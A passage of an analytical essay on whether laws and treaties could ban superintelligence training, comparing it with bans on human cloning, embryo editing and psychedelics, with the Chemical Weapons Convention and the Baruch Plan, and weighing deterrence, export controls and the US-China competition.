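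The treaty would go further and prohibit research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but think a limit on computing power would fail without it. Most cloning and editing bans did not have to go that far, because publishing a paper on embryos does not produce a baby. David Nichols's papers on psychedelic compounds are a closer parallel, because strangers used them to make drugs. A government cannot withdraw a more efficient training method once it is public, even if it punishes the inventor.

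A training ban also has to prevent the first offence, because prosecution after a dangerous model exists comes too late, as it did after the births in He Jiankui's case. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and according to Barnett there is no reliable way to prove that its developer has deleted every copy.

### Whether cloning bans held only because few people wanted clones

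The evidence mostly suggests that human cloning was easy to decline, since few customers ever came forward and no clones appeared even in countries without bans. This makes cloning a weaker example for people who believe that humanity can decline a technology. Where patients wanted a forbidden or unapproved treatment more urgently, many found it. Families went abroad for mitochondrial replacement, and underground therapists always had clients for MDMA.

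Embryo editing weakens the objection a little. The startups have investors and would-be customers, and so far they seem to have stayed within American restrictions. But the technique isn't ready, so they have not yet had to choose between obeying the law and selling a working product.

The pharmaceutical industry is a better test of whether companies obey the law when large profits are at stake. Companies that hope to sell psychedelic medicines put them through expensive licensed trials, even though underground therapists offer the same drugs without approval. A company is much easier to punish than an underground therapist because it has laboratories, investors and a reputation to protect. AI developers resemble drug companies in this respect, and would probably be just as reluctant to break the law in their home countries.

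But a drug company follows the rules partly because a successful trial allows it to sell the drug. A permanent ban on superintelligence would offer no such reward. The drug record therefore suggests that licensing AI training could work, but it is weaker evidence about whether a ban would.

Existing models could reduce the demand for forbidden ones, as reprogrammed cells reduced the demand for research cloning. A hospital or law firm may be satisfied with a good model from 2026. But an army or a software company wants a better model than its rival has, so existing models cannot satisfy it if the rival keeps improving.

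### What scholars of restraint conclude

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, is more optimistic about restraint. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that economic forces are weaker than people think and that societies often hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning, genetic manipulation of people and the development of recreational drugs. She thinks cloning and genetic manipulation would make countries more competitive, but observes that countries largely hold back from both "without explicit coordination".

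That example supports Grace's argument less than she suggests. A cloned or edited child would take two decades to contribute anything to an economy, and nobody has shown that the contribution would be large. Some countries also coordinated, including through a 1998 European protocol against human cloning. Grace is more persuasive when she argues that an AI likely to destroy everyone, including its makers, has no value to them, so people who understood this would have no incentive to build it. But developers disagree about the danger and can earn a great deal before anyone finds out who was right.

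The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected a longer list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though he says many still need much more analysis. He thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because weapons that nobody built leave few traces in the historical record. But he warns that AI lacks some conditions that helped in the past. Abandoned projects often promised no profit until they were complete, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI models earn money at every stage, and several companies and countries are building them.

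A list of successes also cannot show how often restraint fails. That would require a list of failed attempts at restraint as well, and it is often unclear whether people gave up a technology out of caution or because it did not work. Human cloning in 2002 would be hard to classify for the same reason.

People drafting AI treaties rely mainly on precedents other than criminal bans on research. Scher and colleagues draw on arms control, secrecy laws for nuclear research and the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Arms control is a better guide than the research bans to military competition and inspections. Asilomar is a weak guide to AI companies because they don't agree on a pause or depend on federal grants.

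Scher and colleagues expect law and social disapproval to deter many individual scientists, because "most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". Experience with cloning and stem-cell research supports this. They also suggest paying researchers to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did when it found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists. In Becker's terms, this raises the value of obeying the law without requiring the authorities to catch anyone.

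Barnett and Scher work at the same institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But both are frank about the obstacles. Barnett argues that governments could still restrain AI if they acted soon, but that cheaper training, the spread of chips and the creation of a dangerous model could each make restraint impossible, perhaps without anyone noticing when that happened.

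### A ban by one country and a ban by agreement

A national ban on cloning can achieve much of its purpose even if other countries do nothing. If a clinic abroad clones a child, the harm falls mostly on that child and the women involved, and the ban has at least stopped domestic clinics from doing the same. Supporters of an AI ban fear a danger that would spread across borders, so moving a training run abroad could leave the risk unchanged, or increase it if the new host supervises developers less.

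Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The first estimate fits the average gap Epoch AI measured, but it covers only the time needed to match today's best American models. Going beyond them could take longer. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the leaders can skip costly experiments by learning from published work, rumours or the leaders' own models. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have to find the next steps themselves.

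American companies might also try to leave, as a gene-editing startup reportedly did when it looked for a home in the United Arab Emirates. But AI training requires far more than a clinic, and the US government could refuse to export the chips. Germany had no such option when it restricted stem-cell research. Sen. Bernie Sanders's data-centre bill would stop construction in the United States and ban chip exports for AI to any country without comparable safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, presents this as a way to stop a global race.

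Export bans slow rivals without stopping them. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the broader claim that countries that regulate AI must lose to those that do not, and argues that regulation need not prevent research. This is a reasonable defence of safety rules and licences, but a ban on training does prevent the research it covers.

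International agreements have a mixed record in the older fields. Nearly every country has joined the United Nations drug treaties, which restrict LSD, psilocybin and MDMA but allow scientific use. The treaties do not cover ibogaine, which is one reason Americans can travel to Mexico for it. Governments began discussing a worldwide cloning treaty in 2001, when almost all of them opposed creating cloned babies. They could not agree on whether to ban research cloning as well, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration. Negotiators on AI would face a similar dispute over how much to forbid, with far more money and military power at stake.

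The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the most useful model, because it combines international inspections with a requirement that each member make violations a crime at home. Members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States and China would lead the inspections and each country would set its own penalties for forbidden research.

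The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan, was less successful. The United States proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have learned from such comparisons, finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious agreements possible, even if most of them fail. It also reports a warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. If the United States offered to freeze AI at its present level, with American companies ahead, China could object as the Soviet Union did.

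An agreement can also increase what a company or government gains by cheating. In the earlier example, a company that obeyed along with all its rivals was worth $400 billion, and a 20% chance of conviction was enough to deter it from breaking the law. But if everyone else has stopped, the only developer of a more powerful model might be worth $1 trillion instead of $500 billion. The chance of conviction would then have to exceed 60%, as it did under a national ban with rivals abroad. Unless inspections make detection likely, an agreement could leave the temptation to break the law as strong as before.
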